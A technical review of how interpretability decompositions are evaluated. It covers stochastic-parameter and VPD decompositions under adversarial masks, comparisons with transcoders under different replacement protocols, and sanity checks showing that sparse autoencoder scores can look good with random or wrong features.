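The control run, trained without the adversarial loss, reconstructed the output less well than the main decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues add that an optimiser can find masks that make decompositions trained without this loss worse than random. But by the estimate above, the main decomposition is also worse than random after 160 steps. Adversarial training seems to make the damaging masks harder to find without eliminating them. The evidence for how much it helps is limited to a single control run.

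Christensen and Smith applied SPD to one layer of GPT-2 small, without the adversarial and frequency minimality losses. Bushnaq and colleagues object that nobody applying SPD had measured reconstruction under adversarial masks, which they regard as necessary for claiming mechanistic faithfulness.

The control run suggests that the GPT-2 decomposition would probably do badly under such masks, but nobody seems to have run the test. The damage might be smaller than in a model with every layer decomposed, because decomposing one layer gives an optimiser fewer subcomponents to combine.

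### A small circuit that passes the easy test

The choice of mask also affects which circuits researchers find. Bushnaq and colleagues gave the model the text "< u , v", after which it predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. To find which subcomponents were responsible, they kept the subcomponents fixed and searched for new causal importances that were as low as possible while still giving ">" a high probability.

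With the causal importances as masks, this search kept only 14 subcomponents. The resulting circuit is easy to follow. Attention in layer 2 passes information about the opening bracket to the MLPs in layers 2 and 3, which make a closing bracket more likely. The circuit predicts ">" correctly under the masks used to find it but fails completely under adversarial masks. A search that included stochastic and adversarial masks kept 158 subcomponents.

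Their other example has more detailed figures. After "The princess lost", the target model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The table shows the probability of "her" in circuits found with different masks.

| Masks used in the search | Subcomponents | Causal importance as mask | Stochastic | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal importance as mask | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Stochastic and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

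The six-subcomponent circuit passes the stochastic test, giving "her" a higher probability than the target model does, but it fails when an optimiser takes four steps to choose the masks adversarially. A search using only stochastic masks found a circuit with 14 subcomponents, and adversarial masks again reduced the probability to below 0.0005. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six subcomponents are enough to promote "her" but do not suppress other pathways that would predict different words.

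They accept that the six subcomponents are meaningful but object to concluding that the others do nothing. The same six also predict "her" after "The lady lost" and correspond almost exactly to the two strongest pathways in the larger circuit.

An experiment on the bracket example provides some evidence that the extra subcomponents play a part in the model's normal behaviour and aren't there only to resist the optimiser. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the circuit's layer 1 attention outputs at the last position from the target model, the probability of ">" fell from 0.547 to 0.015. When they removed the same subcomponents from the larger circuit, the probability stayed at about 1.000 with causal importances as masks, as if layer 1 attention didn't matter, but fell to 0.021 with adversarial masks.

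The adversarial result matches the target model here, and the other result is badly wrong. But adversarial masks always push the probability down, so they were likely to match the target model on a harmful removal. A harder test would use a removal that does little harm, such as taking out all but one of the circuit's layer 3 attention outputs, which lowers the target model's probability only to 0.498. If the adversarial score also stayed high after that removal, it would be much better evidence that the adversarial test tracks the model's computation.

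The larger circuits aren't faithful copies of the model either. Circuits found without adversarial masks often outperform the target model, which Bushnaq and colleagues treat as a further sign of unfaithfulness. By that standard, the 150 subcomponents are suspect too, since they give "her" a probability of 1.000 when the causal importances serve as masks, compared with 0.586 in the target model. This can happen because the search rewarded a high probability for that one word, even above the target model's. Rewarding a match to the target model's whole distribution at that position would avoid the problem. Bushnaq and colleagues describe this option but did not use it in these examples.

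### When the test is too strict

Perfect robustness may be the wrong goal. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that testing with an unrestricted optimiser would rule out decompositions that most people would consider correct, because superposition makes every unused circuit interfere slightly with the ones in use. This interference normally does little harm, since the small effects point in different directions and mostly cancel.

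Suppose that 9,700 unused subcomponents each raise or lower the logit of some wrong token by 0.01, at random. Together, they typically change it by about √9,700 × 0.01, or 1. An optimiser that removes only the subcomponents that lower the logit can raise it by about 4,850 × 0.01, or 48, which would ruin the prediction even though no single subcomponent has an important effect.

Bushnaq and colleagues want the test to find systematic defects, meaning masks that change the output on many inputs when they shouldn't. Their evaluation therefore shares the r values across all the texts in a batch. Values that exploit the interference on one text are then unlikely to work on the others. In the example above, if the optimiser had to use one set of masks for 10,000 tokens with unrelated interference, it could raise the wrong logit by at most about 0.4 on average.

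Training follows this principle less closely, because every position in every text of the batch has its own r values. This seems to allow the fine-tuning that the argument rules out, but the optimiser makes only three updates per batch, so it can do little to adapt the values to any one text.

The argument explains why a good decomposition might fail against an unrestricted optimiser, but it doesn't account for the results at 160 and 320 steps, because those tests already used shared masks. If the interference on different texts is unrelated, it should contribute little to a KL divergence of 25 or 40 nats over 128 texts, so most of the damage probably comes from systematic defects.

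Two reasons for caution are that the average could hide enormous errors on a minority of tokens, and that the optimiser may still have adapted to the particular texts in the batch. Applying the masks found on one batch to fresh texts would show whether it had. If the masks also caused damage there, the decomposition would have a defect that matters well beyond the original batch.

Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is less robust than they would like, and they suspect that much more robustness is achievable. They don't claim that interference accounts for the whole shortfall.

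### Robust enough for its intended use

Complete robustness is too much to ask, and Bushnaq and colleagues admit that they have no fully satisfying alternative. They suggest a practical standard based on which ablations researchers might actually perform, and on which texts. A decomposition is robust enough if those ablations are unlikely to break it. Even if one does cause errors on a few texts, the edited model may still behave as expected on nearly all the others.

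This is reasonable for the intended kind of edit. Someone who removes the subcomponents needed only for biology chooses them by topic, not by searching for a combination that ruins texts about cooking. Their choice is very unlikely to match masks that an optimiser took 160 steps to find.

The answer works less well when researchers use optimisers themselves, as they do when searching for small circuits. No one would have found the six subcomponents for "her" by choosing masks at random. Gradient descent found them because they gave a high score, and nothing steered it away from masks under which the decomposition is misleading. The same could happen if someone used gradient descent to decide which subcomponents to remove from a model. Testing against an optimiser is the realistic test for these uses, because the damaging masks are a real possibility.

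Combining the explanations of two texts requires a level of robustness between what random masks and worst-case masks test. The masks it uses are very specific, though neither random nor adversarial, and neither the average over random masks nor the worst case shows how well they work. Bushnaq and colleagues' main uncertainty is how much adversarial robustness this merging requires.

Merging would be fairly easy to test directly by running the model on one text with the subcomponents needed for a second text also switched on, and repeating this for thousands of pairs. The fraction of pairs with a large KL divergence would show how often merging fails, which is more relevant to the practical answer than a number of optimiser steps.

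Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that one way to improve the optimiser is to have it concentrate on combinations of the subcomponents that other texts in the batch need. It would then be looking for the worst case among masks similar to those people would use. A decomposition that passed this test could still fail under stranger masks, but those failures would matter much less.

The practical answer also changes what a good score means. The same decomposition could be robust enough for removing a topic but too fragile for finding small circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues take a similar view. They hold that a circuit contributing only interference is slightly involved in the output, so an account that omits it is mostly, not completely, faithful. They think the much shorter description is worth this loss.

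If faithfulness is a matter of degree, a single list of needed subcomponents is too rigid. Bushnaq and colleagues propose training the predictor to estimate how much accuracy would be lost by leaving out each subcomponent. Researchers could then choose a short, rough account or a long, accurate one from the same decomposition. The current causal importances only partly allow this, because training pushes them towards 0 or 1.

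## Whether sparsity and loss can be compared across methods

If two methods use the same number of active parts, we can conclude that the one with the lower loss has parts closer to those the model uses, but only if the active parts are of similar size in both methods and neither method was trained more directly for the test. Bushnaq and colleagues' comparison of VPD with transcoders shows how much these conditions matter.

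### What counts as one active part

A per-layer transcoder imitates a single MLP. Each latent responds to one direction in the MLP's 768-dimensional input and adds one direction to the output, so each latent has 1,536 weights (ignoring constants). A latent in a cross-layer transcoder also responds to the input of one MLP, but it adds a separate direction to the output of that MLP and of every later one. In a four-layer model, a latent in the first layer therefore has one input vector and four output vectors, or 3,840 weights.

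A VPD subcomponent belongs to one weight matrix. Each MLP in the target model has two matrices, one leading into its 3,072 neurons and one leading out. A subcomponent of either matrix has 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 weights, and reproducing the MLP requires active subcomponents from both.

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore report sparsity in three ways. They count active parts per module (a transcoder layer or a weight matrix), active parts per reconstructed MLP, and the total number of weights in the active parts. The table shows what each count would be if every module had ten active parts.

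| Method | Per module | Per MLP reconstruction | Total active weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder | 10 | 10 | 61,440 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 10 | 25 on average | 107,520 |
| VPD | 10 | 20 | 307,200 |

The cross-layer figure is 25 because reconstructing the first MLP uses ten latents, while reconstructing the fourth uses forty. At the same L0 per module, VPD has five times as many active weights as a per-layer transcoder, so the choice of count could easily change which method looks better.

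Even the count of active weights leaves out two advantages of VPD. First, its active subcomponents pass their results through the target model's 3,072 neurons, which can combine them in complicated ways, whereas the contributions of active transcoder latents are just added together. Second, VPD's large predictor network can use later tokens to decide which subcomponents are active, whereas a transcoder chooses its latents from the MLP's input at the current position. The choice of active parts can carry information about the right output, which counting those parts doesn't measure.

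### The comparison with ordinary transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs of the target model at once and measured the CE degradation. Their transcoders used BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest latents across a batch of text, so an average of k latents are active per token, but the number can vary between tokens. VPD had lower CE degradation at a given sparsity than both kinds of transcoder under each of the three counts.

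The differences in the size of the parts therefore don't explain VPD's lead. The difference in training might, because VPD trains on the model's final output, while an ordinary transcoder trains to reproduce its MLP's output activations. An ordinary transcoder uses some of its latents for features of those activations that barely affect the prediction, so those latents do little to reduce CE degradation.

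An earlier experiment on SAEs indicates how large this effect can be. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs of the same design with different objectives. The "local" SAE minimised the activation error. The "end-to-end" SAE instead minimised the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those made from the SAE's reconstruction. Both also had a sparsity penalty. The table gives the results for three SAEs at the same point in GPT-2 small.

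| Training objective | L0 | CE degradation |
|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end, plus activation error at later layers | 36.8 | 0.125 |

Changing only the training objective reduced the number of active latents by 60% at almost the same loss. The latents are the same kind of object in every row, so this gain can't come from dividing up the model differently. A lead for VPD over locally trained transcoders is therefore weak evidence that splitting the weights is better than imitating the layers.

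The end-to-end SAE also had a much larger activation error than the local one at every later layer. Braun and colleagues had anticipated that its reconstruction might produce the right output by taking a different route through the rest of the model, for example by exploiting a transformation that the model normally uses for something else. The objective in the last row discourages this by also penalising the squared error in the activations at all later layers:

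loss = KL divergence + sparsity penalty + average activation error at later layers

This brought the later activations about as close to the originals as the local SAE did, while keeping most of the reduction in L0.

Braun and colleagues considered the objection that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They replied that good explanations should account for as much of the model's performance as possible, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly. This is a reasonable way to choose a training objective, but a low KL divergence is less informative once the SAE has been trained to achieve it. For example, the output score of their end-to-end SAE did not reflect how far the activations between the SAE and the output had drifted.

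### Three ways to replace the layers

To remove the difference in objectives, Bushnaq and colleagues trained new transcoders on the KL divergence of the final output, with k set to 8, 16 or 32. This required a decision about what each transcoder should receive as input when the others are also in place. They used three protocols:

- In the **error-propagating** protocol, all four transcoders are in place, and each one receives the residual stream as the earlier ones have left it, including their errors.
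- In the **clean-input** protocol, all four are again in place, but each one receives the residual stream from an ordinary run of the original model. Errors still reach the output, but no transcoder has to process another's errors.
- In the **single-layer** protocol, one transcoder replaces one MLP and the rest of the model stays as it was.

They trained per-layer transcoders under each of the three protocols and cross-layer transcoders under the first two, then tested every transcoder under all three. The table shows the main CE degradations, in nats, that they report for per-layer transcoders and VPD. "Best" marks the lowest value among several transcoders.

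| Method and training protocol | Error-propagating test | Clean-input test | Single-layer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoders, error-propagating | 0.32 (best) | 1.6–2.2 | – |
| Transcoders, clean-input | 2.9–3.5 | 0.18 (best) | – |
| Transcoders, single-layer | 0.56–0.99 | – | 0.13–0.19 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

VPD no longer does better than the transcoders when they are trained on the same kind of objective and tested under the protocol used in their training. At k = 16, CE degradation in the clean-input test is about 0.23 for the clean-input transcoders and about 0.42 for VPD.

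The gap may slightly overstate VPD's disadvantage. VPD did not train with the rounded masks (threshold 0) used to score it, whereas the transcoders trained on exactly the replacement that the test used. Even so, anyone who looked only at this test would prefer the transcoders.

The other tests reverse the ranking. In the error-propagating test, the clean-input transcoders raise the loss from 2.71 to between about 5.6 and 6.2, which means the right token typically gets a probability between 1 in 270 and 1 in 500. Cross-layer transcoders show the same pattern, while VPD's degradation hardly changes.

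### Did the transcoders learn to compensate?

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained together learn to correct one another's errors rather than each imitating its own MLP. For example, the first MLP might add 10 to some quantity in the residual stream and the second might add nothing. If the first transcoder adds 8 and the second always adds 2, the total is right and the output is perfect. The problem would show up in the single-layer test, because the original first MLP followed by the second transcoder gives 12.

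The strongest support for this reading comes from the transcoders trained with error propagation. In the clean-input test, they received the same inputs as the original MLPs, and the loss still rose by at least 1.6 nats. A good imitation of an MLP should work on the inputs that the MLP normally receives, so these transcoders did not learn the MLPs' input-output functions.

The opposite failure is harder to interpret. The clean-input transcoders had never received a residual stream containing errors, so the error-propagating test gave them unfamiliar inputs. They might have failed because they were fragile, even if they hadn't learned to compensate for anything. The single-layer test separates these explanations better because it gives a clean-input transcoder exactly the inputs it trained on, so unfamiliar inputs could not cause a large error there.

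VPD's stability is also less impressive than it appears. Its training often masks only some of the matrices, which creates conditions similar to all three tests, and Bushnaq and colleagues themselves offer this as an explanation of the result. But each set of transcoders was trained under only one protocol. A fairer comparison would train transcoders while replacing a random selection of the MLPs at each step, sometimes with clean inputs and sometimes with errors. If those transcoders were also stable, the varied training would explain the stability, and any method could adopt it.

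Another useful baseline would be transcoders trained with Braun and colleagues' penalty on activation errors at later layers. This penalty is meant to discourage the kind of alternative route that Bushnaq and colleagues suspect, but the transcoders in the matched comparison were trained on KL divergence without it.

Bushnaq and colleagues also attribute VPD's stability to the fact that its parts sum to the original weights and use the original neurons. They argue that a masked MLP carries out some of the original MLP's computations, rather than being a different function trained to resemble it. This distinguishes VPD from transcoders and limits its ability to introduce computations that the original MLP doesn't perform. But VPD can still divide the weights incorrectly, as the earlier example of a matrix split into 18 narrow pieces shows.

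VPD's single-layer result is puzzling because its degradation stays in the same range whether one MLP is masked or all four. If each masked MLP introduced its own error, masking one should do much less damage than masking all four. The single-layer transcoders behave this way, with a degradation of 0.13 to 0.19 for one and 0.56 to 0.99 for four. The errors of VPD's masked MLPs may partly cancel when all four are in place, which would also be a form of compensation.

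The numbers are also hard to reconcile with VPD's whole-model results, where rounded masks on all 24 matrices raised the loss by only 0.23 nats. Masking only the MLPs should raise the loss by less than that, yet the comparison shows a larger increase. It may have used different decompositions or text, but the discrepancy makes small differences between VPD and the transcoders hard to trust.

VPD's developers ran the comparison and chose the sizes, settings and training protocols of the competing transcoders. This may have favored VPD, because researchers usually know best how to get good results from their own method. The developers published the test in which VPD loses its lead, and they limit their claim of a better trade-off to "standard training objectives". But the comparison covers one small model, and its most favorable result for VPD depends on tests that resemble VPD's training.

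### Evidence from other teams

Studies of image models confirm that the protocol matters. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes 32 transcoders for an image generator and warns that small errors in each can build up over the generator's layers and repeated processing steps. It therefore measures both each transcoder's own error and the image generated with all 32 in place. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), per-layer and cross-layer transcoders behave very similarly when they replace the MLPs of an image classifier. Both stay close to the original model when they replace only late layers, but do worse when the replacement covers every layer and every part of the image, a weakness that a comparison limited to late layers would have missed.

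In language models, the ranking of two methods can depend on which error researchers measure. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared transcoders with the MLP's own neurons, keeping only the most active neurons on each token. In a four-billion-parameter model, this pruning gave a high KL divergence and a normalised activation error above 1, which is worse than always guessing the mean. After they trained a linear map to correct the pruned MLP's output, its KL divergence was lower than the transcoders', but its activation error was still considerably higher. Giving the correction a direct linear path from the layer's input reduced the activation error further without improving the KL divergence.

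Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. This fits Braun and colleagues' results, but the comparison has the same confound as VPD's. The correction was trained partly on KL divergence, so the neurons may have done better because of that objective. Fitting the same kind of correction to the transcoders would show how much of the difference the correction explains. The correction also has about 6.6 million weights in each layer, all used on every token, and none are included in L0.

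Their other test measures how a layer responds to small changes in its input. The Jacobian is the matrix that gives the effect of a tiny change in each input number on each output number. In one layer, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the original MLP's, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Latents that closely matched single neurons accounted for nearly all of this similarity, and the remaining latents alone reached about 0.05.

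This may help explain why transcoders fail when errors propagate. An error from an earlier layer changes the next layer's input, and a transcoder with the wrong Jacobian will respond to that change differently from the original MLP, even if it has not learned to compensate. The evidence is indirect, since it comes from a different model and from transcoders trained in the ordinary way. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that latents in two cross-layer transcoders were less similar to neurons the more they relied on their connections to later layers. They think this suggests that those connections are unfaithful, but call the investigation preliminary.

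Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, compare VPD and transcoders more directly, though not by their loss. They decomposed one weight matrix in each of three language models with up to eight billion parameters, aiming for an L0 of 32. The parts are much easier to compare when a transcoder replaces a single matrix, because an active latent with input direction v and output direction u then contributes u(vᵀx), exactly as a fully active VPD subcomponent does. Both are rank-one matrices of the same size. The remaining difference is that the transcoder's parts don't have to sum to the original matrix.

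They tested the parts by editing the model. For a chosen feature in the matrix's output, they removed the parts with the strongest estimated effect on it and measured how much of the resulting change fell on that feature. They divided this by the same measurement for an equal number of random parts, so a score of 1 is no better than chance. The transcoders scored 3.0, 4.3 and 2.5 on the three models, compared with 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 for VPD. VPD's parts were also near chance on an interpretability test in the two larger models. Adding a version of VPD's random-mask loss to the transcoders reduced their editing scores to 0.6, 2.6 and 1.0.

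These results seriously challenge the idea that VPD's training generally produces better parts, but the comparison is also imperfect. Cao and colleagues were promoting their own method, and they applied VPD to isolated matrices in much larger models than the one its developers had studied. They report that VPD's sparsity penalty was often too weak or too strong, and they didn't adjust it automatically in the main VPD runs, so the match in L0 may have been poor. They also used an SAE to define the features they tried to edit, which may favor methods that train on activations. The transcoders' better editing scores therefore don't show which method would have the lower loss at equal sparsity.

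If a network's true features are known, methods can be compared without relying on loss. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares an SAE and a transcoder this way, using a transformer whose MLPs are sparse by design. The SAE has the easier task, because it only has to reconstruct the MLP output it is given, while the transcoder must predict that output from the MLP's input. Yet the transcoder did better on every measure in every configuration. The SAE's average similarity to the true features was only between 0.37 and 0.47, where 1 is a perfect match. The transcoder has an advantage because its design closely resembles that of the sparse MLP, but it also did better when it and the MLP selected their active features differently. The same network could be used to test whether VPD or a transcoder comes closer to the true features, and whether the closer method also has the lower loss.

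## Whether meaningless decompositions also score well

Researchers have tested several times how easily a wrong SAE decomposition can score well, by making decompositions they know to be wrong and scoring them. The results show three problems: an SAE can reconstruct activations well with the wrong features, a score can be nearly the same whether or not a system has learned anything, and a score can vary so much by chance that a small difference between two SAEs means nothing.

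### SAEs with random parts

An SAE's encoder determines which latents are active, and its decoder holds the direction that each latent adds to the reconstruction. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with one of these two halves fixed, wholly or partly, at random values. They reasoned that if the usual scores measure how well an SAE has learned a model's features, fully trained SAEs should do much better than these baselines:

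- The frozen decoder keeps every direction at its random starting value, so training mainly adjusts the encoder.
- The frozen encoder does the reverse. Random weights determine what each latent responds to, and training adjusts the decoder and the threshold at which each latent becomes active.
- The soft-frozen decoder lets directions move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

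Otherwise, the baselines had the same training as ordinary SAEs. The table shows results for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model with two billion parameters. Each SAE had 73,728 latents, with about 160 active per token. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses one latent to detect a concept, such as the language of a text. Guessing would score 0.5. Editing measures whether changing some latents can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others.

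| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues also tested how easy the latents were to interpret. A language model described what activates a latent, and a second run of the model used the description to predict which passages would activate it. Accuracy averaged 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for one with a soft-frozen decoder. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7.

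Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. This is somewhat generous, because no single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. They compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each measure, so the headline probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the headline editing score from the soft-frozen one.

The claim is weakest for reconstruction. The trained SAE leaves 14.8% of the variance unexplained, compared with 21.5% for the soft-frozen decoder and about 50% for the other two baselines. In tests on three layers of two models, the trained SAE's reconstruction was significantly better in all 30 comparisons, while its probing score was significantly better in 21 and its editing score in 20.

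Reconstruction can therefore separate trained SAEs from random ones, but only if both scores are available. On its own, a score of 0.785 would look respectable. The soft-frozen versions of two newer SAE designs also explained about as much variance as a fully trained SAE of the older ReLU design, so published scores alone would not show which SAE's directions had been trained without constraint.

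### How random the baselines are

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine similarity of up to 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent's cosine similarity to a real feature can therefore be almost thirty times that of a random direction.

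Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent getting within 0.8 of a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but this rules out only a close match. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which reduces the free component to 0.31. Variance explained, the measure of reconstruction, then fell to 0.691, the probing score to 0.637 and the editing score to 0.681. Variance explained fell the most.

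The frozen decoder has a different limitation as a control, because its encoder is fully trained. Probing and interpretability scores depend only on when latents are active, which the encoder determines. Chanin demonstrated this by shuffling the decoder directions of a published SAE, so that each latent added another latent's direction. Probing with five latents scored 0.858 before the shuffle and 0.857 after it, and the interpretability score stayed at 0.790, but the editing score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Shuffling should also ruin the reconstruction, so measuring reconstruction would detect this error, which the popular probing and interpretability scores cannot detect.

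Chanin also set the SAE's weights to random values and did no further training, except to adjust a threshold to keep the same L0. This SAE did worse on all six benchmarks, although its probing score of 0.744 might have been mistaken for that of a weak but meaningful SAE. Wrong decompositions are evidently much harder to detect with benchmarks when training has improved their scores.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a judgment of SAEs. Some direct evidence also suggests that latents in ordinary SAEs affect the model's output. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied latents tied to a single word, where the expected effect is fairly clear. Deleting these latents significantly lowered the model's logit for the word in 178 of 208 layers across several models and SAE types.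 But they chose latents whose directions were close to the word's own vector, which made an effect on that word likely from the start. The effects also differed considerably between types of SAE, so a latent's importance may depend on how researchers trained the SAE.

### Transformers that have learned nothing

A random transformer has no learned mechanisms for an SAE to discover, so Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used random transformers as a control in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on open language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of each model. The first version replaced every weight with a random value, drawn to match the mean and variance of its trained matrix. The second kept the trained word vectors and randomised the other weights.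 The third was the original model before training.

In an even less meaningful comparison, the trained model received a new random vector every time a token appeared. The same word therefore had a different vector each time, and the activations carried no consistent information about the text.

In the largest model, the interpretability scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the scores for random inputs were close to chance. Variance explained was also generally closer between trained and random weights than between either and random inputs. A high score on these measures therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found something the model learned.

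The fraction of loss recovered is not useful for this comparison. A random transformer predicts text very badly whether or not an SAE replaces its activations, so there is hardly any performance to lose. KL divergence would still be meaningful, because it compares the random transformer's outputs with and without the replacement.

One possible explanation is that text is already sparse and random layers preserve this. Suppose that the activations entering a layer are

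x = Dz + noise

where z is a list of features, mostly zero, and the columns of D are their directions. After multiplication by any matrix W, the activations are

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The directions have changed, but the list z is the same, so an SAE can still recover it. The ReLU units in a real layer complicate this, but Heap and colleagues found that passing word vectors through a small random network made them, if anything, easier to reconstruct sparsely. They leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve sparsity or add to it.

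The SAE's latents may accurately describe what the random transformer's activations contain. For example, one latent was active on the word "tasks". But it would be a mistake to treat that latent as evidence of a learned computation.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random transformers when they measured how many different tokens activated each latent. In random transformers, most latents were active on only one or a few tokens at every depth, while in trained models, latents in later layers were active on a wider range. Some latents in the trained models were active on many tokens and still easy to explain, as one would expect if they represented abstract concepts.

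The control has produced different results in earlier work. Heap and colleagues cite studies in which interpretability scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and SAEs found much more structure in a transformer trained on chess than in a random one. They suggest that useful chess concepts need not be rare in the way words are. In their own experiments, random weights lowered the scores more in small models than in large ones. They state that they are not claiming SAEs learn nothing more from trained models than from random ones.

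Reconstruction metrics also detected one kind of bad SAE better than interpretability scores did. When Heap and colleagues trained SAEs with far too few latents and only four active at a time, variance explained and the fraction of loss recovered were clearly worse, but the interpretability scores hardly changed.

### Good reconstruction from the wrong features

Artificial activations let researchers check the features directly. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation vector by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so every SAE had the right size and sparsity.

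When all the features were equally common, three of the types explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. For one of them, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents on each input, recovered 99.9%.

In a more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four types now had similar reconstruction scores, each explaining about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%.

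The 7–9% of features that the SAEs found were mainly the most common ones. Under the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, so finding those might be enough for some purposes. But this defence doesn't apply when all features are equally common, and in that case the same three types of SAE failed almost completely.

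Part of the explanation is that a large dictionary has many directions to choose from. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with it. Using that direction removes 0.34², or about 12%, of the vector's squared length. If 20 successive choices each removed 12% of what was left, less than a tenth of the original squared length would remain. Later choices would do somewhat worse, and an SAE doesn't search for directions one at a time, but 67% is still not a high score for a dictionary of this size.

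The artificial features in this test occur independently of one another, unlike concepts in text, so Korznikov and colleagues repeated it on a benchmark with correlated features. In the table below, recovery is the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest latent.

| SAE type | Target L0 | Variance explained | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 100 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| TopK | 20 | 0.897 | 0.644 |
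| BatchTopK | 100 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 100 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| JumpReLU | 20 | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| Matryoshka | 100 | 0.840 | 0.375 |
| BatchTopK | 20 | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 20 | 0.773 | 0.309 |

Korznikov and colleagues take these results as confirmation that SAEs can combine good reconstruction with poor recovery, and the Matryoshka SAE that explains 84% of the variance is an example. But in the same table, SAEs that explained more variance also tended to recover features better. Variance explained and recovery put the eight SAEs in almost the same order, and the only two that swap places differ by 0.002 in variance explained.

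It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. TopK was by far the best at finding artificial features, but on Gemma's activations its frozen versions were again competitive with the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK's success with the artificial features is due to the artificial setup.

The features an SAE finds also depend on the coordinates used to measure its training error. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) studies the last step of a network, where a matrix called the readout turns activations into logits. Suppose the readout multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1. An error in the first direction then adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error of the logits as an equal error in the second, so an SAE trained to reconstruct logits will concentrate on the first direction. Undoing the multiplication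 changes how much each direction's error counts without adding or removing information.

Xiao and Wilson made artificial data from 16 known features in eight dimensions, with two active at a time. SAEs matched the true features best when trained in the coordinates where the features had been created. When Xiao and Wilson created the features first and then applied the multipliers, SAEs trained with the multipliers removed had an average cosine similarity of 0.836 with the true features, compared with 0.503 for SAEs trained on the logits. When they created the features directly in the logits, the averages were 0.482 with the multipliers removed and 0.836 on the logits.

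On three language models, each kind of SAE usually scored better on the measure it was trained on. SAEs trained without the multipliers had lower error in all 18 tests when it was measured without them, and those trained on logits reconstructed the logits better in 17. The result of comparing the two by activation error would therefore depend largely on the choice of coordinates, and nobody knows which coordinates are right for a language model.

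One partial answer is to predict from the training data which coordinates will work better. Xiao and Wilson can do this, but they have shown it only within one family of artificial data. They also found that longer training reduced one of the reconstruction gaps from 0.0198 to 0.0016, so some differences may reflect slow training more than a lasting preference for certain features. The other partial answer is to avoid choosing coordinates by evaluating with KL divergence or CE loss, which don't depend on how the activations are scaled.

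### Scores too noisy to rank SAEs

Chance can also hide a real difference or create a false one. Chanin scored one published SAE five times on each benchmark, changing only the random choices in scoring, such as which latents to test. From the spread of the results, he calculated how far apart two single scores must be for the difference to be reliable. The minimum difference was 0.016 for interpretability and 0.035 for probing with a single latent.

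Some of Korznikov and colleagues' close results may come from a test too noisy to detect a real difference. Their trained SAE scored 0.721 on probing and the frozen decoder 0.692, a gap of 0.029. A gap of this size is hard to measure with that benchmark, although Chanin's threshold is only a rough guide here because they averaged three training runs and used other SAEs. A newer version of the benchmark uses 113 datasets instead of five and can detect differences of about 0.004. Repeating the comparison on it would show whether the frozen decoder really comes so close.

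Reconstruction scores are much less noisy. Chanin trained four deliberately different SAEs and compared the differences between their scores with how much each SAE's score fluctuated during training. The ratio was 14.2 for activation error, 10.4 for KL divergence and 8.4 for CE loss. It was between 5 and 7 for the newer probing benchmark and only 1.8 for interpretability.

He then trained four similar SAE variants from three random starting points each. Only seven of the 34 scores he examined clearly distinguished the four variants, and four of those seven were reconstruction scores. On several of the other scores, a different variant scored best for each starting point, so a researcher who trained each variant once would have chosen between them more or less at random.

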